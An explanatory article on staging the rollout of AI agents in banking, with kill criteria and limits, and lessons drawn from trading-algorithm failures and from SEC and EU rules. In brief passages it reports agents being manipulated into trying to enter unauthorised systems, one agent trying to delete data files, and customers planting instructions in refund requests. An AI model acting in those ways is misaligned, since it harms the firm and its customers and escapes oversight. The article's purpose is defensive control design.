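# Staged rollout and kill criteria for AI agents in regulated industries

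## What staged rollout and kill criteria are

Staged rollout means putting a system into service in steps, each allowing more volume, value or independence than the last. A kill criterion is a condition, written down before launch, under which the firm must stop or withdraw the system. Both ideas are older than AI, but they matter to banks, insurers and health services now because these organisations have begun to use AI agents, which use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions through software tools without a person directing each step.

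An agent's mistake can be a consequential action, meaning one that moves money, changes a binding record or affects a person's rights or health, whereas a chatbot's mistake is usually a false statement that a person can still catch before acting on it. Regulators have tended to treat an AI system as a fixed product that affects the world through a human user, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out, but an agent acts without that user in between.

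An imaginary bank uses an AI agent to handle card refunds. A customer writes that a shop charged them twice, or that a parcel never came. The agent reads the message, looks up the transaction, checks the bank's rules, and pays or refuses the refund. The bank receives 20,000 such requests a day, averaging $60 each, so the agent decides $1.2 million in claims a day, or $50,000 an hour if requests arrive evenly over 24 hours.

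The agent can go wrong in several ways. It can pay the wrong person because a fraudster quoted someone else's purchase. It can pay twice if the payment system is slow to confirm and the agent records the delay as a failure, then sends the money again. It can also refuse valid claims, which leaves each customer $60 short but costs the bank nothing that day. Double payment is a realistic fault. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example in its June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), of an agent that uses a language model to choose its next steps. The model introduces an element of chance, and the agent may duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or act outside its range.

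Human clerks make all these mistakes too, and a 1% error rate (200 customers and $12,000 a day) might be no worse than what the bank has now. But an agent's mistake can spread further than a clerk's. A clerk who spends five minutes on each request decides 96 in an eight-hour day, so one who has misunderstood a rule can misdirect less than $6,000 a day, and other clerks may well apply the rule correctly. An agent that misapplies the rule does so on every request the rule covers. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), attributed the new risk primarily to "the ability for something to be done at pace" in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

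### The ladder of stages

Firms differ in the names and number of steps, but a cautious bank might climb like this:

| Stage | Requests a day that the agent settles | Average value a day |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | none | none |
| Shadow mode | none | none |
| Suggestions that a clerk carries out | none | none |
| Canary release, 1% of requests | 200 | $12,000 |
| Wider release, 10% and then 50% | 2,000, then 10,000 | $120,000, then $600,000 |
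| Full service | 20,000 | $1.2 million |

In the offline test, the bank runs the agent on old requests whose right answers it knows, using a simulated payment system. Some projects should end at this stage. The FSB draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business but kept its existing non-AI model, because the new one did not consistently perform better and its training data did not represent live data. Testers should also attack the agent. In a case study from the final guidance of October 2026, summarised in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An offline test cannot show how today's customers would write to an agent, because the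 old requests were written to a clerk.

In shadow mode, the agent runs on real cases, but only people's decisions take effect. Clerks settle all 20,000 requests, the agent records how it would settle the same requests, and the bank studies the disagreements. Someone has to judge each disagreement, since the clerk is sometimes wrong. Because the agent never actually pays a refund, shadow mode can't show what it does when the payment system fails to respond, so the double-payment fault stays hidden however long the bank waits.

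In the next stage, the agent makes suggestions and a person carries them out. In another illustration in the FSB draft, an insurer gives a language model to only some of its claims staff. A qualified person reviews all output before use, and no output goes straight to customers. The insurer extends the system only after further tests, including tests of whether its answers stay stable. This protects customers to the extent that reviewers actually check the output, which is uncertain.

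A canary release lets a new version act on a small share of real cases so that the firm can compare the results before widening its use. It is named after the caged birds that miners used to detect gas. In software, as Google's *Canarying Releases* explains, engineers change only part of a service for a limited time, then evaluate the change to help decide whether to continue. The changed part is the canary, and the rest is the control. For the bank, the canary is the 200 requests a day that the agent handles, and the control is the 19,800 that clerks still handle. The bank should choose the 200 at random, because easy requests would make even a poor agent look good. It should also compare the two groups over the same days. If a large shop's website breaks, the surge in refund requests then affects both groups, and the bank won't blame the agent for it.

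The practice needs some adjustment when it is applied to financial transactions. *Canary Release*, a guide for software engineers, says a canary should run for minutes or hours, unlike experiments, which take days to gather enough data for statistical significance. A web page crash shows up at once, but a refund sent to a fraudster looks like any other refund until the real cardholder or the shop complains, perhaps weeks later. A bank that widened its canary after a few hours without complaints would therefore know little about whether the refunds had gone to the right people.

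Each wider release then needs its own evidence. Good work on small, ordinary claims suggests that a human clerk is ready for harder ones, but the same inference is weaker for an agent. An agent that the AI company Anthropic set to run a vending machine improved substantially in its second trial at the company's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. The FSB seems to have moved to a similar view. Its June draft advised firms to adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), dropped that advice and warned that agents reason differently from people and may pursue the goals they are given in ways that nobody expected.

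The process continues after an agent reaches full service. The FSB draft warns that outside suppliers may change the model underneath a product without adequate notice. The bank would then be running an agent whose test results came from a different model. A new version should go back at least as far as shadow mode.

### Four separate questions

The FCA expects AI systems to start transactions and execute decisions "within agreed parameters". To set those parameters, a firm has to decide how much the agent may do, who must approve, what makes it stop, and what happens to the actions it has already taken. People often conflate these four questions, but a firm can answer one well and leave another unanswered.

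Transaction limits cap the value, number or speed of an agent's actions, for one action or in total. A canary release needs them even though it gives the agent only a small share of requests, because an agent caught in a loop could pay a single request 500 times. The bank might therefore cap each refund at $500 and the canary's total at $15,000 a day. To enforce the caps, it needs a pre-action check, an automatic test outside the agent that can block an action before it takes effect. The check can also confirm that the refund does not exceed the original charge, that it goes to the card used for the purchase, and that the purchase has not already been refunded. If the bank only wrote these rules into the agent's instructions, the agent could misread them, or a customer could persuade it to ignore them.

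The approval threshold is the value or risk above which a person must approve an action. Suppose the bank sets it at $200. The agent then pays smaller refunds alone, sends those between $200 and $500 to a clerk, and cannot pay anything larger. The FSB draft lists approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. It also suggests keeping agents out of payment systems altogether, so that a person executes each payment. The Singapore government's framework for agents calls for human approval especially before irreversible actions such as payments, according to Fintech News Singapore. Because a threshold on single refunds doesn't catch many small errors that add up, the bank also needs a limit on the total. Without one, the agent could pay five thousand wrong refunds of $60, a total of $300,000, and no clerk would review any of them.

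Rollback means returning to an earlier version or process, which does not correct actions the agent has already taken. Correcting them requires reversal, which includes recovering money from people who should not have it, and finding and paying customers whose valid claims the agent refused. The FSB draft notes that rollback is challenging or impossible for some AI systems, and that people may find an agent's unauthorised actions difficult or impossible to remedy. Rollback also requires that the earlier version or process still be usable. At five minutes a request, 20,000 requests a day occupy about 208 clerks for a full working day, and a bank that let those clerks go when the agent reached full service could not carry out its rollback plan.

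*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), has separate headings for limits on an agent's powers, checkpoints for human approval, technical controls, and the responsibility of end users, but none for reversal.

### Kill criteria and kill switches

The most confusion is about what makes the agent stop, because "kill switch" has become the common name for the whole subject. A kill switch is a mechanism that stops the agent from acting, such as cutting off its access to the bank's payment system. The FSB draft describes a range of such mechanisms, from complete shutdown to gradually handing the work back to people. A kill criterion is the firm's advance decision about when to use the mechanism.

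Under one kill criterion the bank could use, if the agent pays more than three purchases twice in any one day, the head of card operations withdraws it that day and clerks take over its requests. This specifies what to measure, the level, the period, who acts and what that person does. A criterion such as "we will withdraw the agent if errors become unacceptable" would leave people with a project to defend arguing over what counts as unacceptable. The FSB draft generally prefers performance thresholds that firms set before seeing any results, though it says this may be harder with agents, because the firm has to judge the steps as well as the outcome.

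A circuit breaker, which falls between a kill criterion and a kill switch, pauses the agent automatically when a measure reaches a set level, such as refunds per minute at twice the usual rate. A false alarm causes only a short delay, so the bank can set the breaker to trip easily. Withdrawing the agent is expensive and calls for stronger evidence. Software teams sometimes automate withdrawal too. *Canary Release* describes a technique, pioneered by the company IMVU, that monitors business metrics and automatically rolls back a release when they worsen by a statistically significant amount.

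A kill criterion and a kill switch are of little use without each other. If the bank has no criterion, stopping the agent depends on whether someone on duty is bold enough to use the switch. Without a working switch, the bank cannot stop the agent in time even when the criterion requires it. If it takes forty minutes to find the engineer who can cut off access, a fault that costs $50,000 an hour costs another $33,000. The criteria also have to cover harms that do not show up as spending. An agent that began refusing every claim would stay within all its transaction limits, so the bank also needs a criterion based on, for example, the share of refusals that clerks overturn when they re-examine a random sample.

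### What a regulated industry adds

A bank's duties to its customers still apply during a trial, so it cannot simply apologise if the trial goes badly, as an online shop testing an agent on its own refunds could. In Britain, the Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The bank owes this duty equally to the 200 people whose requests fall into the canary each day and to the other 19,800.

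Britain's Senior Managers Regime also makes particular executives answerable for particular parts of a firm. Rusu told Reuters that the FCA would apply it, along with the Consumer Duty, to agents. The FCA has since published the Mills Review, on AI in retail finance. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, assumes that both regimes will stay unchanged and expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), reports the review's acknowledgement that both will come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. A named manager should sign each move to a later rollout stage and each kill criterion.

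A supervisor can read a regulated firm's records and punish the firm. It may ask, years later, why the bank raised the agent's share of requests from 1% to 10% on a given date, and a criterion written before launch is far better evidence than a recollection. The bank also needs its logs to reverse the agent's actions, since it cannot repay customers it cannot identify. The firm remains responsible for its agents' decisions, but the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, observes that most governance frameworks assume clear approval points and identifiable decision-makers, while agents make thousands of small decisions at machine speed.

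### Trading algorithms and AI agents

Agents of this kind are too new to have much of a track record. Among similar systems, trading software has the longest. For decades trading firms have let software send orders without a person approving each one, and failures such as the one at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 have publicly tested their controls. Pre-action checks, called pre-trade risk checks in trading, are routine, as are limits, kill switches and circuit breakers. However, this record concerns trading algorithms, and AI has so far added little to it. Practitioners from the member firms of FMSB, a standards body for wholesale markets, reported in February 2026 that AI that deals with the market runs inside existing trading systems, under human supervision and established controls, and does not operate autonomously.

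The lessons from trading algorithms apply to AI agents only as far as the two are alike. A trading algorithm can only send, change or cancel an order. An order consists of a few fields, such as the instrument, price and quantity, so a check on those fields covers most of what the algorithm can do. The refund agent has many tools, which let it write to the customer, edit an address, close a case or make a payment. The FSB draft notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and err in any of them. A check on the payment will not detect that the agent changed the customer's address four steps earlier.

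Trading algorithms and AI agents also take different inputs. A trading algorithm mostly takes in numbers, which other traders can distort to mislead it but which cannot contain instructions. An agent that handles refunds reads free text from strangers, who can write that the bank has already approved the claim and the agent should pay at once.

Agents also vary from run to run. Given the same data in the same state, a conventional trading algorithm sends the same order, so engineers can replay a failure and confirm that they have fixed it. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, and small changes in wording can change its output a great deal. One successful test therefore proves less, and the bank has to run each test many times. The difference is one of degree, since some trading firms use self-learning algorithms. *AI in Capital Markets*, from the Dutch markets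 regulator AFM, lists harmful outcomes from those algorithms as a risk alongside agents.

The most important difference for kill criteria is probably how soon an error shows. A trading firm can value its positions continuously and see a loss build within seconds. The bank can do something similar for runaway volume or double payments, so the trading controls should transfer well to those errors. They are poorly suited to judging the merits of a claim, because a pre-action check can establish that $60 is going to the right card and has not gone there before, but it cannot establish whether the parcel arrived.

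## Trading algorithms that ran out of control

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already filled, an error much like the refund agent's double payments. Everbright Securities in Shanghai and Goldman Sachs in New York also had expensive accidents in August 2013, as did Citigroup in London in May 2022. All four firms had at least some controls, so the public accounts help explain how a limit or an automatic block can fail to stop an order.

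### Knight Capital's router

Knight carried out about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. One of Knight's systems, a router named SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Such a router must count the shares bought by the small orders and stop sending them once the total reaches the number the customer asked for.

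Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003, originally counted the shares it had traded to determine when to stop sending orders. Knight left the old code on its servers, and in 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. If the function were switched on again, it would now keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

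In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once activated it. A "yes" would send an order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on servers with the old code. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

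Knight staged the installation of the software but not its use in live trading. The exchange's programme had not started, so presumably no server received live orders of the new kind before 1 August, and that morning all eight were open to them. A canary release on one server would probably have missed the fault, since seven of the eight were sound. Adding the servers to live trading one by one would have been more useful, because the trouble would have begun when the faulty server joined and the engineers would have known where to look.

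Knight did get a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, as some early orders passed through the router, another system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Its trading moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. The final loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

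Knight's $2 million limit on its 33 Account should have caught this. The account held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, and the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. But Knight had never connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so a person had to notice the breach and intervene. This was difficult because the monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when volume was heavy, and did not display the limits. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources.

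Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. The router had no such software and no check that compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it, which the SEC gives as an example of a control Knight lacked. The router was making roughly 1,500 trades a second to fill a couple of hundred orders, so even a very high threshold would have triggered a stop early. Knight did limit how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but that limit did not apply to orders that, like these, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

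Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was understandable, since rollback is a standard remedy and the trouble had started the same morning the new code went into use. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers began running Power Peg too.

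The old code had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag. Rolling back a program does not restore the orders, data and other systems around it, so a bank that brings back last month's refund agent could have the same problem if it has since changed its payment system. Knight's team would have done better to disconnect the router before looking for the cause. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market", which is a kill criterion.

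Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a system after a weekend exercise, used the data to quote prices on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

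Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges. By then Knight had merged with another trading firm.

### Citigroup's basket order

Citigroup's accident began with a person's typing error, and the trading algorithm worked as designed. The case is still relevant to AI agents because they can also issue wrong instructions, and it shows in unusual detail what happened to such an instruction as it went through a bank's checks.

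On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box, and each unit was worth about $7,684. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

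A data fault then hid the mistake. The index price was unavailable that morning, so the system used −1 instead. The field the trader checked therefore showed the order's value as 58 million multiplied by −1, or −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 the system displayed a pop-up box with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the largest financial firms, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The box let the trader either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks together. The trader overrode them without scrolling down.

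One of those warnings concerned the basket's total value, which was far above a soft limit of $100 million. Because of the missing price, the warning read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", "wave notional" being the bank's term for the total. A last confirmation box did show the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked OK. Research on dismissed warnings makes this less surprising, and the first box made dismissing them easy, since one click could clear hundreds of unread messages.

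The automatic controls did better:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

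Citigroup sold the remaining $1.4 billion, a small part of almost all the 284 orders that reached the market. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks caught so much only because the error was so large. One rejected any order of more than $2 billion in a single company's shares, but none limited the basket as a whole. A basket of shares in 349 companies could have reached nearly $700 billion without breaching the $2 billion limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the basket total since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had extended it to London. The FCA concluded that the New York block would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup installed a block on the total in London eleven days after the accident.

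Another control suspended an order if the share price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident two years later. The control suspended only eight orders on the morning of the accident, fewer than it would have at 5%. When a firm relaxes a limit in an emergency, it should probably give the change an expiry date, so that keeping the looser limit requires a new decision.

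Slow trading also helped. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day, so in nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Citigroup's traders use the algorithm to get a good average price, but here its slow pace also gave someone time to notice.

The trader found the mistake without help from the staff whose job was to watch for such errors. At 09:07 the trader saw that the desk's exposure was the opposite of what it should have been, and after several attempts cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. Eight minutes before the order, the desk that monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders had handed over to another desk because of staff leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. It spent part of the time answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it also called other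 desks and read newswires to find the cause. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the order was cancelled, got no reply, and tried again four hours later.

The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls over the previous four years. It also found that the firm tested its systems one at a time and never tested how an order travelled through all of them. An accident in May 2018 had exposed a weakness in monitoring. An exchange rejected both halves of a matched purchase and sale because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase and resent part of it, but noticed the rejected sale only after the market closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Their screen did not rank alerts by size or link related orders. The two regulators' penalties for the 2022 accident came to about £61.6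 million, more than the trading loss.

### Goldman Sachs's lifted blocks

Citigroup's hard blocks stayed in place partly because the trader could not lift them. At Goldman Sachs, on 20 August 2013, automatic blocks stopped a stream of wrong orders, but an employee restarted it.

Goldman kept provisional orders for options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) inside the bank until a customer's order matched them. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case, explains that these orders were never supposed to reach an exchange on their own. The day before the accident, the bank introduced new software with a configuration error that turned provisional orders into live ones and gave each a price of $1. Before the market opened, Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015). Within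 minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded.

Goldman had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing messages when their rate passed a set level. When the breakers tripped, an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems, lifted them. Staff did this repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions. The employee believed he had the authority to lift them, and nobody objected, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). But he had not obtained the option traders' authorisation, and nobody had told Mission Control about the new software, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015).

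That last detail helps explain the employee's decision, because someone who knows that new software started the day before will interpret a surge of messages differently from someone who thinks nothing has changed. The SEC also found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on circuit breakers and that the responsible employees did not fully understand it.

Staff may get used to resetting a breaker without checking why it tripped if it often gives false alarms. The published summaries of the case don't report how often Goldman's breakers tripped on a normal day, so habit is only a possible explanation. Lifting a block lets the system act again, so it needs its own rule. A bank with a refund agent might let anyone on duty pause it, but require whoever restarts it to know why it stopped and get the responsible manager's agreement. A second trip within the hour could be a kill criterion.

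Goldman's pre-action checks were also too loose before the opening, when they allowed a much wider range of prices than during normal hours. With the normal range, they would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. Separately, the bank calculated how much of its capital its trading was using only once every 30 minutes, a long gap given that Knight's whole failure lasted 45 minutes, and it had no automatic stop if the total went over the limit. This second failing played no part in the accident.

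Goldman lost $38 million but could have lost $500 million, slightly more than Knight lost. The options exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the contracts under their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. Two of the exchanges voided about 80% of the erroneous contracts, according to a news report that Better Markets reposted as *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013). Knight had to keep most of its trades, a contrast drawn that week in the broker Themis Trading's *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013). The gap between the two losses is therefore weak evidence of which firm had better controls.

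A month later, the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group made up mostly of finance academics, objected to cancelling mistaken trades in *Breaking Bad Trades* (2013). The committee argued that when an exchange cancels a trade to help the firm that made the mistake, the other party loses as much as that firm gains, and loses more if it has already made a second trade to offset the first. It preferred rules that block a doubtful trade beforehand unless the trader waives the block and accepts the consequences. Someone who traded with Goldman at an absurd price perhaps deserves little sympathy for losing a windfall, but someone who had hedged in good faith has a stronger case. Similarly, if the bank takes back a mistaken $60 refund after the customer has spent it, the customer has a problem that a check beforehand would have prevented.

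### Everbright and the trades that stood

Four days before Goldman's error, the state-controlled broker Everbright Securities sent 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) of mistaken purchase orders to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. This case is less well documented, mostly in press reports and the exchange's own account, so it is not fully clear how the error happened.

Everbright's program exploited small price gaps between an exchange-traded fund and the shares it holds. When the fund cost more than the shares, the program bought the shares, exchanged them for units of the fund and sold the units, as the finance professor Ouyang explains in *光大乌龙指*. The gaps close too fast to do this by hand. On 16 August, defects that the Chinese securities regulator described as "program call errors and quota control failure" sent a mass of orders straight to the exchange, according to WatersTechnology's *CSRC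 Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. There was apparently a limit that did not work, and trades worth 7.27 billion yuan went through.

The regulator's findings, reported in *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013), suggest a rushed launch. Everbright had begun designing the system only in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. It had not tested the system enough to find the flaws, and the department that ran it had never been part of the firm's internal risk control system.

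The exchange's checks did not stop the orders because each one was within its rules on price and quantity, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. Only the total was wrong, a gap that Citigroup's limit for each company also left. The main Shanghai index rose by almost 6% between 11:05 and 11:07. Exchange staff telephoned Everbright at 11:07 and reached managers who were out of the office or did not know enough to explain. Everbright seems to have had to cut the power to stop the trading, judging by the title of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013). Everbright told the public what had happened at 14:19, more than three hours after the orders.

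Unlike the American options exchanges, the Shanghai exchange let the trades stand. Chinese law protected trades that complied with the rules, the exchange had no precedent for deciding which ones to undo, and investors who had sold at the high prices would have lost money from a cancellation. Everbright's loss at that day's closing prices was about 194 million yuan ($32 million), according to Bloomberg's *Everbright at Risk of Fines as China Seeks to Boost Confidence* (2013).

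China's securities regulator fined Everbright 523 million yuan and banned it indefinitely from most trading on its own account, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). It also banned four managers from the financial markets for life, according to Cai in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). These penalties were for insider trading. On the day of the error, Everbright had sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through funds and taken a large futures position that would gain if the market fell. This reduced its own risk, possibly at the expense of investors who did not yet know why prices had jumped. A plan for stopping a system should therefore also cover what the firm may do to protect itself before it has told the people affected.

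### Comparing the cases

| Case | Main control failures | Time until the stop | Firm's trading loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Missing: a check of orders leaving the router against orders entering it. Not connected: the $2 million account limit | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
| Everbright, 2013 | Missing: coverage of the department by the firm's risk controls. Defective: the quota control | About 2 minutes | About $32 million at that day's prices |
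| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Overridden: circuit breakers on the rate of messages. Too loose: price checks before the opening | Less than an hour | $38 million after cancellations |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Missing: a hard block on the total value. Overridden: the soft warnings | About 14 minutes | $48 million |

Everbright's orders took about two minutes, too little time for a committee to meet or an engineer to find a fault. When errors happen this fast, only an automatic control that acts before the orders are sent could prevent most of the loss. Cases like these can't show how often such controls work, because they become public when controls fail. If the hard block on Citigroup's New York desk stopped a mistaken basket at some point after 2013, there was no loss and probably no public report. Without records of such successes, nobody can calculate a control's success rate, or how rare a failure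 like Knight's is among the many firms that install new trading software every week. Citigroup's accident is a partial exception, since the regulators recorded what the blocks stopped as well as what they missed.

Most of the detail also comes from regulators, who were building a case that each firm had broken a rule. Knight and Goldman settled without admitting or denying the findings, and Citigroup received a 30% discount on its fines for settling. Firms that settle have little reason to contest doubtful details. The Shanghai exchange was answering journalists who asked why it had not closed the market or warned investors. Basic facts such as times, amounts and numbers of orders are probably reliable, but claims about what would have prevented an accident are less certain. The SEC says that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted Knight's loss, which is plausible, although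 a second technician might also have missed the server.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, because an investigator who starts from the accident sees only the alert that mattered, while the person on duty had to deal with all the others as well. Knight's 97 emails now seem impossible to miss, but the staff who received them did not routinely read such messages. As an indication of the usual volume, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's monitoring system produced more than 100 alerts about abnormal trading on an average day, of which staff referred roughly one in 25, or nearly 1,000 a year, for further investigation.

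## The controls that trading rules require

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, before all four accidents. It is the main American rule on checking orders before they leave a broker. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, a year before Knight's loss, and the SEC later fined Knight under the rule. The EU's more detailed rule for trading algorithms followed in 2017. Both rules require certain kinds of control but let firms set almost all the numbers.

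### The American rule

Only members can trade on an exchange, but by 2010 brokers had begun to let customers send orders straight there under the broker's identifier. In the loosest arrangement, called "naked" access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange, so a broker might not know about trades it was legally responsible for. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the market access rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it sends 120,000 orders, worth $720 million. At $6 million a second, even a very alert person with a stop button would let through millions of dollars in orders.

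The rule therefore requires checks before an order reaches the market, and it covers the broker's own trading as well as its customers'. The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for itself, and block orders that would take the total over either. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes, either because the price or size is out of range or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. Finally, it must block orders for securities that the broker or customer is barred from trading, and keep unauthorised people out of the system.

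The rule does not give a dollar figure for any threshold. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leaves the choice to a broker's reasonable business judgement, but says the broker should be ready to show why it chose a figure, how the figure limits its exposure, and how it keeps the figure under review. A bank would benefit from keeping the same three records for the $500 cap on its refund agent.

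These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may use software from an exchange or another supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and only the broker may adjust the limits during the day. The broker must also do its own review of the software rather than rely only on the supplier's assurances. Customers who want to trade more have a reason to loosen a limit. In the bank, the team with a target for refunds handled has a similar reason, so it should not be able to change the agent's caps, and neither should the agent. Safeguards that an AI company builds into its model may be useful, but the bank does not control them, and the company can change them.

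SEC staff accept manual checks only for orders that people handle entirely by hand. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic. At least once a year, the broker reviews whether the controls work, and its chief executive certifies that they comply. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

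The SEC received 47 comment letters on its proposal, and nearly all supported the aim. The letters are good evidence of what people with trading experience thought necessary, but they don't show how many accidents the rule prevents. Knight's loss doesn't show this either, because Knight had broken the rule. A fair test would compare similar firms with and without the controls, but the rule bound every broker from the same date, so there is no comparison group.

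### The European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which traders know as RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standard"), binds investment firms that use trading algorithms. Britain has kept a version of it since leaving the EU. Its articles are roughly in the order of an algorithm's life, from development to retirement.

Articles 5 to 7 require the firm to test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it works in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off when necessary. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from live trading, and must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with each exchange's systems. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch and every substantial update. The firm must also record what each material change was, when it was made, who made it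 and who approved it. Under Article 11, the firm must tell the traders in charge, the compliance staff and the risk staff about changes to how a system works. Such a notice could have helped Goldman's monitoring unit, which lifted the circuit breakers without knowing about the new software.

Article 8, on controlled deployment, is the closest that either rule comes to requiring a canary release. Before launch, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. According to the preamble, the limits should be cautious and monitoring should be closer at this stage, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. But Article 8 does not require the firm to compare the algorithm with a control group, or specify how long the limits should last or what evidence would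 justify raising them.

Article 12 requires "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the venues it uses, and to identify the algorithm and the trader behind each order. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets supervisor, described this ability as essential but indicated that firms do not need a single button for all their systems. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill functionality or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

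RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch and a written policy on when to use it, but leaves most of the kill criteria to them. As a partial exception, Article 15 requires the firm to cap how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches the cap, the system disables itself and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

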